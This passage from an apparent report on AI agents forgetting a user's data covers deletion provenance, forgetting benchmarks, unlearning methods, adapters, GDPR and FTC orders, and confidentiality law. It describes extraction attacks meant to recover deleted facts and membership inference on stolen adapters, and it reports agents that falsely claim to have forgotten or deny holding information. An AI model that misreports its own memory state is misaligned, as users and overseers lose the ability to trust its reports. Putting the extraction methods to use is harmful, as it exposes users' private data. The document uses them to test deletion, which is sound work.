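The fourth step matters for an agent in the middle of a task, which has already used the fact in its plans and in the saved results of processing its input. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) reports tests in which deleting memory left leakage unchanged. In 80% of episodes with another incomplete method, agents acted on a preference the user had withdrawn. If the fact arrived at step τ and the agent has reached step *T*, exact removal requires redoing at least *T* − τ + 1 steps, or 29 steps for a fact that arrived at step 12 of 40. Replaying only the affected part worked as well as a full restart and reprocessed up to nine times less text.

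### Ten items from one remark

Suppose the provider has recorded where everything in the seller's account came from. Nine other items trace back to her March remark, not counting caches, backups or the adapter.

| Item | Made from | States $400,000? | What the provider does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her March message | Nothing earlier | Yes | Deletes it |
| The agent's reply, which repeats the figure | March message | Yes | Deletes it |
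| Index entry for the March exchange | March message and reply | No | Deletes it |
| Memory entry, "Would accept $400,000 for the house" | March message | Yes | Deletes it |
| Summary of her circumstances | Memory entry and many conversations | Yes | Rebuilds it |
| Profile line, "Prefers a quick sale to the best price" | March message and two questions about moving vans | No | Infers it again from the van questions, or drops it |
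| The agent's reply in May, when she asked how low she had said she would go | March message and May question | Yes | Deletes it |
| Index entry for the May reply | May reply | No | Deletes it |
| Log of a mortgage calculator opened at $400,000 | Memory entry | Yes | Removes the amount |
| Unsent draft to her broker about a price cut | Summary | No | Asks whether she wants to keep it |

A search for the figure would find six of the ten items. If the seller deleted only the March conversation, and the provider also removed its index entry, seven items would remain, and four of them would state the figure. The graph leads to all ten only if every program that wrote one of them also recorded its sources. In tests by Saleh and colleagues, deletion by provenance reduced recovery to zero, but their provenance records were complete. A provider that starts keeping such records today won't have them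 for two years of existing memories.

Even a complete graph leaves out connections between things the seller typed herself. No program made her May question from her March message, so deleting the message would leave the question, which shows that she had a minimum price.

### Secrets spread over several messages

Someone might also work out the price from facts that the seller never asked the agent to forget. Suppose she had mentioned that she owes $310,000 on her mortgage, needs $66,000 for the deposit on her next house, and expects selling costs of 6%. At a price of $400,000, the selling costs are $24,000, and the three amounts add up to $400,000.

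Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, tested deletion with 456 secrets of this kind, which they placed in long invented conversations. Each secret had at least one message that stated it and about eight others that supported it without stating it. Let *D* be the messages that state the secret, and let each set *S* be a smallest combination of other messages from which a reader could infer it. A deletion *X* succeeds if

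*D* ⊆ *X*, and *X* ∩ *S* ≠ ∅ for every *S*.

So the provider must delete every direct statement and at least one message from every combination. For the seller's price, deleting the message about the deposit would be enough, but if she had stated the mortgage balance twice, deleting only one of those messages would not be.

Zhang and colleagues found that three well-chosen deletions were enough to make the average secret unrecoverable, but ordinary memory software seldom found the right ones. They first deleted only the messages that stated the secret. When they gave a model all the surviving records that supported it, the model recovered 85% to 99% of the secrets, depending on the memory design and the model. Next they had a model choose ten more messages to delete out of 20 that the system's search had found. That still left 39% to 76% of the secrets recoverable, mainly because the search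 had found only about half of the supporting messages. Messages about the same people or companies often shared few words with the deletion request, so the search could miss them.

The agents seemed to have forgotten much more. In one configuration, the agent answered only 10.3% of the questions using its normal search, but the same model answered 44.3% when it received the surviving records directly. The normal search missed (44.3 − 10.3) / 44.3, or about 77%, of what was still recoverable. A differently worded question or a better search engine might later retrieve the missed information.

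Because Zhang and colleagues designed the secrets so that a reader could infer them, their percentages don't measure how common such trails are in real accounts. Images can also leak deleted facts. *MemLeak* (2026) reports that deletion by provenance cut leakage from 48.7% to 12.0% in a memory that included images, and that most of the remaining leakage came from images the system had kept. Using a second model to find images related to the deleted facts reduced leakage to 2.0%, but the model flagged 21% of the remaining images for removal. A user might not want to lose a fifth of her pictures to protect one fact, so the provider should show her the flagged images before deleting them, as Ohrimenko recommends for messages.

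Deleting the full account avoids most of this difficulty because it removes the supporting messages along with the secret. The difficulty returns if an employer keeps some of those messages or some remain in another account.

### What happens when users ask an agent to forget

Most people would simply tell the agent to forget something. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works with a benchmark called BEMULA. It has 50 invented dialogues, the longest with 3,500 turns, and 135 requests to forget. The requests cover a single fact (32 requests), a combination of facts (23), a whole category such as finances (26), a conclusion the user never stated (13), a period of time (20), or an old fact that a new one replaces (21).

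Each dialogue has a control version that replaces each request to forget with small talk and is otherwise identical. Without the control, a system that had never stored a fact would seem to have forgotten it. In one configuration, the memory system LangMem recalled only 22% of the target facts even when nobody had asked it to forget them.

The benchmark's 1,742 questions check five things:

- whether the system remembers the target fact in the control version
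- whether it reports, after the request, that it no longer has the fact
- whether it still knows unrelated facts
- whether it can learn a new fact of the same kind
- whether it reveals the old fact under indirect or manipulative questioning

A system gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it also answered the same question correctly in the control version. The questions about unrelated facts and the extraction attempts have similar controls. A request passes only if the system correctly answers both every question about it and all three questions about unrelated facts in that dialogue.

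Another score combines four measures as √(*E* × *A*) × √(*P* × *L*), where *E* is forgetting when asked directly, *A* is resistance to extraction, *P* is preservation of unrelated facts and *L* is learning new ones. A system that wipes its whole memory gets zero for *P* and therefore zero overall. The highest combined score was 31%.

Xie and colleagues tested six memory systems with up to three language models. They also tested a setup called Full Context, which has no memory store and gives the model the entire dialogue. No configuration passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%). The table gives percentages for GPT-5.6-Luna, then for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. With the third model, Qwen3-32B, no system passed any requests.

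| System | Forgot when asked directly | Kept unrelated facts | Resisted extraction | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Context | 26.8 / 53.6 | 73.3 / 46.0 | 27.6 / 32.9 | 0 / 0.7 |
| Naive RAG | 14.7 / 12.5 | 67.3 / 64.7 | 12.9 / 11.8 | 0 / 0 |
| LangMem | 37.9 / 40.6 | 20.0 / 74.0 | 25.6 / 35.7 | 0 / 1.5 |
| Mem0 | 8.5 / 17.0 | 80.0 / 86.7 | 4.7 / 12.6 | 0 / 0 |
| A-MEM | 33.0 / 29.5 | 59.3 / 54.0 | 24.7 / 21.2 | 0 / 0 |
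| LightMem | 17.9 / 12.9 | 88.0 / 94.0 | 18.0 / 10.4 | 0 / 0 |
| SimpleMem | 16.1 / 17.9 | 82.7 / 84.7 | 18.7 / 20.0 | 0 / 0.7 |

The pass mark is strict. A system that independently got each question right 90% of the time would pass only about a fifth of requests, because each request has about 12 questions of its own on average, plus three about unrelated facts. But the systems scored far below 90% on both forgetting and resisting extraction, so they would still have done badly under a more lenient pass mark.

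In most of the failures, the information was still recoverable, usually because the request to forget it never changed what the system had stored. Naive RAG saves each turn and searches for relevant ones, but it has no way to delete anything. It stores "forget that I would accept $400,000" as another record, which adds a copy of the secret. LightMem reorganizes its memory only when the user is away, and SimpleMem never edits a note after writing it. Mem0 can delete entries but seldom did. With these four systems, simple indirect questions and yes-or-no guesses usually got more out of the agent than elaborate manipulation did.

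In other cases the system forgot far too much. With GPT-5.6-Luna, LangMem kept only 20% of the facts unrelated to the deletion request, and those it deleted included a user's street address. Full Context couldn't delete anything, but with DeepSeek's model, 66 of its 81 failures on unrelated facts were answers denying that it had information still in its input.

Replacing an old fact looked much easier. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 62% of the time. But the old value often stayed in memory, and no system resisted more than 30.5% of attempts to extract it. If the seller told her agent that her minimum was now $420,000, the agent might use the new figure but still have the old one in memory.

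BEMULA tests only deletion requests made in conversation, not delete buttons or account closure. Its dialogues are synthetic, and Xie and colleagues tested memory software rather than the finished ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini products. The results show that an agent's "I've forgotten that" is poor evidence of deletion, but not that account deletion fails. A departing user should use the provider's deletion controls or send a written request, and the provider shouldn't leave an erasure request for the agent to interpret.

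### When the model can restore a memory

Deleting the memory store may not be enough if the provider has also trained a model on the user's data. The model could reproduce a deleted fact, and the agent could save it as a new memory. If a memory containing the fact survives, later training could also put the fact back into the model. Wang and colleagues call this "backflow." Their method cleans the memory first and then trains the model to be uncertain about the deleted material, so that old memories don't interfere with the training.

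Xu and colleagues report a test of deletion that used medical questions and a memory of 2,000 entries. After deletion, searches found none of the target memories and could still reach the ones that should remain, but the model answered 73% of questions about the forgotten material correctly. Medical knowledge is a hard test because a model may have learned the answer elsewhere, whereas it could hardly know the seller's lowest price unless someone had trained it on her data. Still, the experiment shows that an empty memory search is weak evidence of what the model itself can answer. The provider should stop loading the seller's adapter on the day it blocks her memories, or her agent could write the price back into memory. Removing information from the weights themselves is a separate problem.

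### What a gap can reveal

Ellis's trial with Gemini showed that a deletion can leave a trace. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) looks for subtler traces by comparing memory after a deletion with memory that never held the record. When the record was present, a small model given 200 attempts at each of 18 test questions disclosed the exact phrase on all of them. After the deletion it did so on three, the same three it could guess without ever having had the record, so by that measure the deletion worked completely.

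The researchers then examined the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers. When they compared the two conditions record by record, they could still detect some information about whether each record had once been there. An ordinary buyer chatting with an agent wouldn't see those probabilities, but someone with technical access to the system might.

Redaction marks leave an obvious trace. Redaction kept the codes secret in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, but "would accept [REDACTED] for the house" still reveals that the seller has a minimum price. The provider should write a new summary that leaves the sentence out. It can keep its record of the deletion request where no agent can read it.

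### An acceptance test

The seller can't test the deletion very well herself. If she closes her account, she has no agent to question. If she keeps it open and asks whether the agent remembers that she would take $400,000, she gives it the figure again. In one of the three models Saleh and colleagues tested, saving a recovered secret back to memory raised the number of times the agent repeated it in a new session from 64 out of 76 to all 76.

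An independent auditor could instead use pairs of test accounts with the same history, except that one account in each pair also contains planted facts. These facts should be invented, because a model may already know real ones. In one test in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026), a model designed to look facts up in a database still produced two of 100 deleted sports facts from its own weights. Some planted facts should be random codes, which no model can guess. Others should resemble real secrets, such as the lowest price a user would accept, and a few should be spread over several messages.

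The auditor leaves the accounts running until the provider's software has written summaries and profiles, then uses the same controls as customers to delete single planted facts from half the accounts and close the other half. The closed accounts have no agent left to question, so the auditor needs access to the provider's data stores to check them, and should also question any other test agents that dealt with those accounts. The table shows the checks and their pass marks, which the auditor and provider agree on beforehand.

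| Check | What the auditor does | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | Asks about every planted fact | The agent knows most of them, or the test can't show forgetting |
| Direct questions | Asks for each fact in a new session | No more correct answers than from the paired account |
| Indirect questions | Asks for related advice, yes-or-no answers and conclusions from several facts | No more correct answers than from the paired account |
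| Surviving records | Gives a separate model everything left that came from the fact or supports it | The model can't recover the fact |
| Unrelated memories | Asks about facts that should remain | As many correct answers as before |
| New information | Gives the agent a new fact of the same kind | The agent learns it |
| Later return | Repeats the questions after the next memory update and after restoring a backup | The fact doesn't come back |

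Whoever tests the deletion should read the full replies, because automatic scoring can miss a leak. Saleh and colleagues found that their scoring program had given two models a recovery rate of zero because it was built for a different answer format from the one they had requested. The models' replies had contained the secret in 77 and 78 of 104 cases.

Testing more planted facts also lets the auditor rule out lower leakage rates. If the auditor tests 300 and recovers none, the true leakage rate is probably below 1%, at the 95% confidence level. With the same result from 30 facts, it could be almost 10%. These figures assume that leaks occur independently, but one neglected cache could expose every fact at once.

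Finally, the auditor lists every place the information could be and marks each as passed, failed or not tested. Xu and colleagues propose reporting the share of places tested alongside the share that passed, and they don't count an untested place as a pass. For an account like the seller's, the list might include conversations, memory entries, the summary, the profile, the index, caches, action logs, backups, the adapter and the moving company's booking agent. Suppose the auditor can't restore a backup or inspect the booking agent, and finds the planted price in a cache. Of the ten places, the auditor would report 80% tested and 70% passed. After the provider clears the cache and passes a second test, both figures would be 80%. The provider couldn't raise them to 100% by taking the backups and the booking agent off the list.

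## When a person's preferences have been trained into a model

The seller's provider could delete every memory it holds about her and still have a model whose weights her data has changed. The remedy depends on whose data went into those weights. Her provider trained an adapter on her data alone. Others pool many customers' data to train a shared adapter or a reward model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. A provider may also use conversations to train the main model that serves everyone. Removing the influence of one person's data is easy if she has her own adapter and practical if the adapter is shared. For the main model, the only known reliable method is to train it again without her data.

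### An adapter for one person

Most adapters use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model's weights sit in large grids of numbers. LoRA leaves a grid *W* unchanged and adds a correction built from two thin grids, *B* and *A*, so the model computes with

*W* + *sBA*,

where *s* is a scaling factor. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With thin grids four numbers wide, *B* and *A* together contain 32,768, or 0.2% as many. Training changes only these, so deleting them restores the original model.

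*Separable Expert Architecture* (Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach, 2026) describes a system built around this property at Microsoft. Each user has a folder of 2 to 5 megabytes containing an adapter, numbers that adjust the style of answers, and a record of the subjects the user favors. Nothing learned from a user enters the shared weights, so the provider can remove a user by deleting the folder, which takes almost no work.

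To test this, they ran two small models with four invented users, left the folders unloaded, and compared the word frequencies in the answers with those of the unpersonalized model. When differences of up to twice the normal random variation counted as a match, the answers matched in 82% of cases for one model and 89% for the other. The rates were 97% and 99% when the limit was three times the normal variation, and 24% and 17% when it was equal to the normal variation. The failures are almost certainly noise, because a model running without the folder is the unpersonalized model. For the same reason, a pass shows only that the software didn't load the folder, and a second copy could still exist on another server. Better evidence would be an inventory of every copy, along with training records showing that the person's data was never used to train shared weights.

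The provider also has to delete the examples it used to train the adapter. Under Schneider and colleagues' approach, a provider would have to regenerate every adapter after upgrading the shared model. That gives it a reason to keep the examples, and the seller's examples may include her March remark.

A stolen adapter can also reveal information about its training data. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) found that LoRA resisted attempts to extract training text, unlike prefix tuning, which trains a string of numbers placed ahead of the user's prompt. But *LoRA-Leak* (2025) shows that comparing an adapted model with the original helps an attacker tell whether a particular text was in the training data (membership inference). That may be enough to uncover a secret with few possible values. For example, someone with the seller's adapter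 and the original model could try every plausible price and see which one the adapter had made unusually likely.

### Adapters and reward models trained on many people

Private adapters take up a lot of space. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) compares one that needs 4.19 million numbers per user with the paper's own design, which needs eight. At two bytes a number, private adapters for 100 million users would take up about 840 terabytes, while the eight-number codes would take up 1.6 gigabytes, plus the shared part of the design.

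The saving is possible because people's adapters overlap. Across four tasks, 32 directions of change learned from one group of users accounted for 54% to 68% of the squared size of the changes in other users' adapters. Those 32 were under 1% of the directions available. Sui and colleagues therefore train a shared set of corrections on one group and give each later user a short code that adjusts the corrections. The design beat eight alternatives on all 12 measures of quality, so providers have a good reason to adopt something like it.

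Later users can still leave easily, since the provider only has to delete eight numbers. Deleting a code does not remove what the shared part learned from the people whose histories trained it. Sui and colleagues keep the two groups separate, but a company that wanted a better product would be tempted to keep training the shared part on more customers' histories.

A provider can reduce the retraining needed to remove someone's data by splitting the training data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining the models' answers. When someone leaves, the provider retrains only the model that used that person's data. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for making models forget, notes that using more parts reduces the retraining for each deletion but leaves the provider with more models to train and maintain. The method also saves less when many people leave together. With 20 parts,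 20 departures spread at random would require retraining about 13 models.

*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) proposes training successive layers of an adapter on successive slices of data, so that a provider can delete a person's data without retraining immediately. The provider switches off the layer that first used that person's slice and every layer trained after it. This removes only one layer if the data was in the last slice, but all of them if it was in the first.

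A pooled adapter is small enough that the best policy is probably to retrain it every month without data from people who have left. Compliance is also fairly easy to prove, since an auditor can check whether the seller's records are on the list of training data and repeat the training if in doubt.

Removing a person's influence is harder with a reward model because the provider uses it to train the main model. Removing the seller's ratings from the reward model doesn't change the main model. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) proposes reversing the effect of selected examples on the reward model and then fine-tuning the main model to match. This takes less computation than retraining, but it is designed to improve bad answers and doesn't guarantee that a person's influence is gone.

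Still, a reward model is a relatively private way to learn from users. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) found that models were much less likely to memorize data used this way than data used for direct fine-tuning. Training on people's choices without a reward model made models more likely to repeat the data, and text memorized in an earlier stage of fine-tuning usually stayed memorized. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) found that direct preference optimization, a popular method that skips the reward model, fits its training examples too closely. Schneider and colleagues use it for their private adapters, which is reasonable because the provider can delete those files. It would be a poor choice for a model that many people share.

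### Forgetting compared with never having known

For the main model, the provider needs a standard for what counts as forgetting. Let *D* be all the training data, *F* the part to forget and *R* the rest. *A* is the training procedure and *U* the unlearning procedure. Xu and colleagues use *A*(*R*), the model that training would have produced without *F*, as their reference. Unlearning is exact if *U*(*A*(*D*), *F*) has the same probability distribution as *A*(*R*). The definition compares distributions because training is partly random, so even two retrainings on the same data give different weights.

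A common approximate version requires, for every set *S* of possible models,

e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[*U*(*A*(*D*), *F*) ∈ *S*] / Pr[*A*(*R*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε.

Unlearning is exact when ε is 0. If ε is 0.1, the probability of any outcome differs by at most about 10% from what it would have been after retraining. Nobody can check this directly for a large language model, because doing so would mean training the model many times. Researchers test the model's answers instead, which provides weaker evidence.

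By this standard, a model that has forgotten the seller should treat $400,000 like any other plausible minimum for a house listed at $460,000, and it might even guess that figure. A refusal to answer doesn't show that the model has forgotten, because the provider may only have trained it to refuse while the figure remains in the weights, where a differently worded question could bring it out. An invented answer can also hide a failure to forget. If unlearning has pushed the model so far from $400,000 that it confidently says $430,000 and never gives the true figure, a buyer who asked for a few hundred guesses could notice that $400,000 was missing.

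### Three ways to push an answer out

The usual methods train the existing model a little more. Let *L*(*F*) be the model's average loss on the answers it should forget, and *L*(*R*) its average loss on the answers it should keep. Each loss rises as the corresponding answers become less likely.

**Gradient difference** minimizes

−*L*(*F*) + *L*(*R*).

The minus sign makes the unwanted answers less likely, while the other term keeps training the model on the rest. Because −*L*(*F*) has no lower limit, training can keep lowering it until the model is damaged.

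**KL minimization** keeps the first term but changes the second:

−*L*(*F*) + average over *R* of KL(*p*₀ ‖ *p*),

where *p*₀ gives the original model's probabilities for the next word, *p* gives the new model's, and KL divergence measures how far apart they are. The model has to go on answering retained questions as it did before, mistakes included.

**Negative preference optimization** adds a brake. For an unwanted answer *y* to a question *x*, let Δ = log *p*(*y*|*x*) − log *p*₀(*y*|*x*), which becomes negative as the answer becomes less likely than it was. The method minimizes

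−(2/β) × average over *F* of log σ(−βΔ), with σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

The push on each answer has strength 2σ(βΔ), which starts at 1 and falls as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 0.1, it is about 0.24 when Δ reaches −20. This basic version has no term that protects the other answers.

None of the three formulas refers to a model trained without *F*, so none defines the point where training should stop. Wang and colleagues criticize methods of the first kind for producing wrong answers and large changes elsewhere in the weights. They instead train the model to answer forgotten questions more like a randomly initialized model. This makes the model uncertain, but it also goes too far, because a model that had never seen the seller's data could still make a sensible guess from her asking price.

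### AUBench

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, tested all three methods in an agent. Their benchmark, AUBench, covers facts an agent can get from its weights, its memory or its tools. It uses an existing set of 4,000 questions, with answers, about 200 invented authors. They first trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on all 200 authors, then used each method to try to remove what the models had learned about ten of them. Those ten account for 200 of the questions, and the other authors account for 3,800.

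The models answered from their weights alone, with the memory system Mem0, with a search tool that read locally stored pages, and with both. The score, F1, is twice the number of words an answer shares with the reference answer, divided by the total number of words in the two. Each cell below gives F1 as a percentage, first for the authors the model should forget, then for those it should keep.

| Model and method | Weights alone | With memory | With search | With both |
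|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before unlearning | 49.8 / 50.2 | – | – | – |
| Llama, gradient difference | 43.5 / 48.7 | 44.7 / 69.7 | 16.4 / 24.8 | 18.8 / 26.1 |
| Llama, KL minimization | 47.9 / 50.4 | 45.9 / 71.2 | 16.9 / 24.8 | 19.1 / 28.5 |
| Llama, negative preference | 27.0 / 34.4 | 32.1 / 46.9 | 14.5 / 15.2 | 15.8 / 23.3 |
| Qwen, before unlearning | 43.6 / 43.4 | – | – | – |
| Qwen, gradient difference | 20.9 / 32.0 | 22.0 / 52.6 | 4.1 / 5.3 | 14.5 / 45.3 |
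| Qwen, KL minimization | 16.8 / 19.1 | 30.1 / 48.8 | 14.9 / 18.7 | 36.9 / 63.0 |
| Qwen, negative preference | 21.9 / 24.7 | 27.5 / 51.6 | 10.7 / 15.1 | 18.3 / 52.8 |

With weights alone, the method that made each model forget the most also did the most damage to what the model should have kept. The forgetting was uneven, too. After negative preference optimization, Qwen's score on the authors' names fell from 51.0% to 1.7%, but the model still scored 31.0% on their parents and families.

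With search, scores fell for all the authors, including those the models were supposed to remember (the second number in each cell), because the models handled the tool badly. The low scores on the authors to forget are therefore not good evidence of forgetting. After gradient difference, Qwen with search gave an empty answer to 58% of the questions about them. KL minimization on Qwen shows most clearly why a provider should test the whole agent. It had the lowest score on those authors with weights alone and the highest with memory and search together.

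Memory raised the scores on the forgotten authors in five of six cases, and Lin and colleagues conclude that it can restore answers removed from the weights. Their setup only weakly supports that conclusion. The shared memory and search stores in the released runs held no record of the ten authors, so the facts can't have come from there. Memories of other authors may have helped the models word an answer, or drawn out something still in the weights. AUBench has not yet tested the case a former user should worry about most, in which the weights have changed but memory still contains a copy of the fact.

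Counting shared words is also a poor way to detect a leak. If the reference answer were "Would accept $400,000 for the house," changing the figure to $430,000 would still score 86% without revealing the true price, while "She'd take four hundred thousand" would reveal it and score zero. Lin and colleagues describe a comparison model trained without the ten authors but report no scores for it, so nobody can tell whether 27% reflects remaining knowledge or is what a model would score without that training.

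### How much one person leaves behind

A provider might answer that none of this matters for the seller, because her conversations are a tiny share of the training data and left a negligible trace in the weights. Hamburg's data-protection authority came closest to making this argument officially in 2024, when it argued that a language model contains fragments of words and probability weights rather than stored texts. The law firm MoFo explains in *Do LLMs store personal data* (2024) that, under the Hamburg and Danish regulators' position, people's data rights can't apply to the model itself.

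Anthropic says in *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* that switching training off keeps a user's new chats out of future training, but that earlier data stays in models already trained and in training already under way. It adds in *How do you use personal data in model training* that rights to object or to have data deleted are limited, and that acting on them in a training dataset can be complex.

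One person's data may leave more than a negligible trace in a model, because models can memorize their training text. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) reviews research showing that models memorize more when they are larger, when a text is repeated in the training data and when the prompt is longer. In some settings, attackers have extracted large amounts of training text.

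Repetition matters most for someone like the seller. Her lowest price might occur only three times in the conversations, so extracting it from a very large model would probably be hard. Her phone number, which was at the foot of every email the agent read for two years, could occur thousands of times. So the argument probably holds for most passing remarks but not for details that recur.

A provider that relies on it should publish a test. The provider could plant random codes in the training data, some once and some a thousand times, and report how many times a code must appear before an attacker can recover it. Regulators are starting to build tools for this kind of testing. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Europe* (2026), the French regulator and other state bodies sought organizations in February to try PANAME, an open-source program that tests whether people can extract personal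 data from a model or identify someone with it.

### What European regulators may order

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) rejected a general exemption for models in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data about people in the training set is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of a query producing such data, even by accident. Regulators must consider every means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data, including direct access to the weights. The test applies to "any data subject", so a low average risk isn't enough if the model reveals one person's phone number.

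An adapter for one person plainly fails the test for anonymity. The EDPB says a model fine-tuned on someone's recordings to imitate their voice can't be anonymous, and the seller's adapter does much the same with her preferences. Regulators have to decide case by case whether the main model is anonymous.

If a provider trained a model on data it had no lawful basis to use, a regulator may fine it, temporarily restrict the processing, or order it to erase the unlawfully used data. If erasing only that data isn't possible, the regulator may order the provider to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. The order has to be proportionate, and the regulator may consider whether retraining would fix the problem. A company that deploys another firm's model should make its own appropriate check that the developer built it lawfully. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running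 it, but the developer's claim isn't enough to establish that it is anonymous.

These powers concern unlawful training. If the seller validly agreed to training and later changed her mind, she would have to rely on her ordinary right to erasure and persuade a regulator that the model still contained data about her. A regulator seems very unlikely to destroy a model with millions of users just to remove one former customer's phone number. It could more plausibly order the provider to filter the number from answers at once and exclude her data from the next model.

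There has been little enforcement. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, partly for training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), this was the only final GDPR enforcement action in Europe over the period when generative AI reached the public, and the Court of Rome annulled it on March 18, 2026.

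Regulators may achieve more by acting before training begins. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their agents or similar tools could reach. Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (December 4, 2026) that they had committed not to, and said that such training breaches the GDPR. This would protect the emails that contain the seller's number, and would also protect her sister and her broker, who never agreed to anything. It doesn't clearly cover what she typed to the agent herself, including the March remark.

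### American orders to destroy models

The FTC has gone further than European regulators in practice, though with smaller models. In 2021 it reached a settlement with Everalbum, a photo-storage app company that had promised to delete people's photos when they deactivated their accounts but, according to the FTC, kept them indefinitely. Everalbum had also used some customers' photos to develop facial recognition. The settlement required it to delete former users' photos, as well as the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

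The FTC obtained similar terms in 2022 from WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent, and in 2023 from the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition in its stores. None of these cases involved a general-purpose language model, which would cost far more to replace. They also depended on the company breaking a promise or a law. If the seller's terms of service allowed training and the provider followed them, the FTC would have little reason to seek such terms.

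### Keeping the person out of the shared weights

It is best to plan for a user's exit before the first training run. Schneider and colleagues concede that their design can't fix a model already trained on users' data. The design also makes personalization shallower, since a small adapter captures less than full training would, but that seems a small loss for an agent that mostly needs to know a user's plumber and preferred tone.

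A provider should store any weights it trains on one person's data in a separate file, and keep private conversations out of shared weights unless the user has expressly agreed. If it pools data with consent, it should record whose data went into each training run. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the trained model, can reduce the risk further.

If a provider has already trained models on a former user's conversations, it can at least tell her which models they are and when it will retire them. It should also keep her data out of their successors, including any synthetic examples the old models generated from it.

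## Keeping a former user's confidences

The provider will still have some information about the seller after any deletion. It keeps her invoices for tax purposes, a backup may survive for another month, and her conversations may have changed a model that the provider doesn't plan to retrain. Article 5 of the GDPR limits how a company may use the data it keeps, based on why the data was collected, but when a relationship ends, the regulation relies mainly on erasure. Lawyers and doctors usually keep the file instead, often because the rules require it, and don't disclose what it contains.

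The seller needs the provider to delete what it can and keep the rest confidential, as a lawyer does with a former client's papers. Deletion is necessary because the provider's silence won't protect a file that a thief or a court obtains. Confidentiality is still necessary because a copy may survive unnoticed.

### Duties that outlast the relationship

If the house is in Maine, the seller's human broker already has a duty of this kind. Under the Maine Legislature's *Duration of the relationship* (2025), a real estate brokerage owes a client only two duties after their agreement ends. It must account for money and property it received, and it must keep confidential any information from the client that could harm the client's real estate activity. The brokerage may disclose such information only if the client consents in writing, the law requires disclosure, the information becomes public through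 the client or another source, or the brokerage has to defend itself against a claim of wrongdoing. A minimum price is clearly this kind of information, so a broker who heard the $400,000 figure would have to keep it confidential after the listing expired. The statute doesn't cover a software company whose agent heard the same figure.

Section 8.05 of the American Law Institute's Restatement of agency law forbids an agent to use or communicate the principal's confidential information for its own purposes or someone else's. The Restatement's ban on competing with the principal applies only "throughout the duration" of the relationship, but Section 8.05 has no such limit, and the official comments confirm that the duty continues after the agency ends. The comments also list a principal's health, life history and personal preferences among the things an agent may have to keep confidential, and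 a learned profile contains much the same information.

American lawyers follow state versions of the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Rule 1.6 protects all information relating to a client's representation, whatever its source. Rule 1.9(c) extends that protection to former clients. The lawyer may not reveal their information, and may use it to their disadvantage only if it has become "generally known." *Scope of the Ethical Duty of Confidentiality*, a chapter on Washington State's version of the rules, adds that the duty survives the client's death and can begin before the client hires the lawyer. By analogy, an agent would also owe confidentiality to someone who tried it for a week and never subscribed.

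The bar association's ethics committee advised in 2017 that information is "generally known" only if the public in the area, or people in the client's trade, widely recognize it. Being available in a court file isn't enough. In *The NCK Organization LTD. v. Walter W. Bregman* (1976), a federal appeals court likewise treated a lawyer's duty as continuing even when other people know the information. If the seller had told her sister and her broker about the $400,000, her lawyer still couldn't use it against her.

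The Washington chapter describes a lawyer named McMurray who represented a woman on a drunk-driving charge and learned about her troubled marriage and her relationship with another man. When she later accused that man of assault, McMurray defended him and used what she had said to attack her testimony. The court suspended McMurray for two months.

Doctors have a similar duty. The World Medical Association's modern version of the Hippocratic oath binds them to keep a patient's secrets even after the patient dies. The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, protects a patient's records for 50 years after death. It lets patients ask for corrections but gives them no right to have a record deleted. HIPAA doesn't cover most consumer AI agents, even when users tell them about an illness in detail.

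Banking offers perhaps the closest parallel to a closed account. In *Tournier v National Provincial and Union Bank of England* (1924), a bank manager told a customer's employer that the customer was overdrawn and seemed to be paying a bookmaker, and the customer lost his job. The English Court of Appeal held that a bank owes its customers a duty of confidence, and Lord Justice Bankes wrote that the duty doesn't end when a customer closes the account.

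### The manager who bought the lawsuit

The best-known American case on a former agent's use of secrets involves George Harrison of the Beatles. Judge Richard Owen set out the facts in *ABKCO Music, Inc. v. Harrisongs Music* (U.S. District Court, S.D. New York, 1981), and an appeals court added further details in *ABKCO Music Inc. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd* (U.S. Court of Appeals, Second Circuit, 1983).

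In February 1971, a company called Bright Tunes sued Harrison, claiming that his song "My Sweet Lord" copied its 1963 hit "He's So Fine." Allen Klein's company, ABKCO, managed Harrison's business affairs at the time for 20% of the gross income. It kept his books and hired the lawyers who defended the suit. Klein also met Bright Tunes' president, Seymour Barash, and suggested settling the matter by buying the whole company. They did not reach a deal, and ABKCO's contract with Harrison ended in March 1973.

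By January 1976, Harrison was offering $148,000 to settle, which was 40% of the song's US royalties. Bright Tunes' lawyer thought it was a good offer. Harrison didn't know that Klein was now bidding on his own behalf. Klein had offered $100,000 for an option to buy Bright Tunes, plus another $160,000 if he used the option after a court found infringement. To support the bid, he handed over three schedules. One listed the song's US royalty income, another updated those figures, and the third gave Klein's own estimate of the song's value, including its future earnings worldwide.

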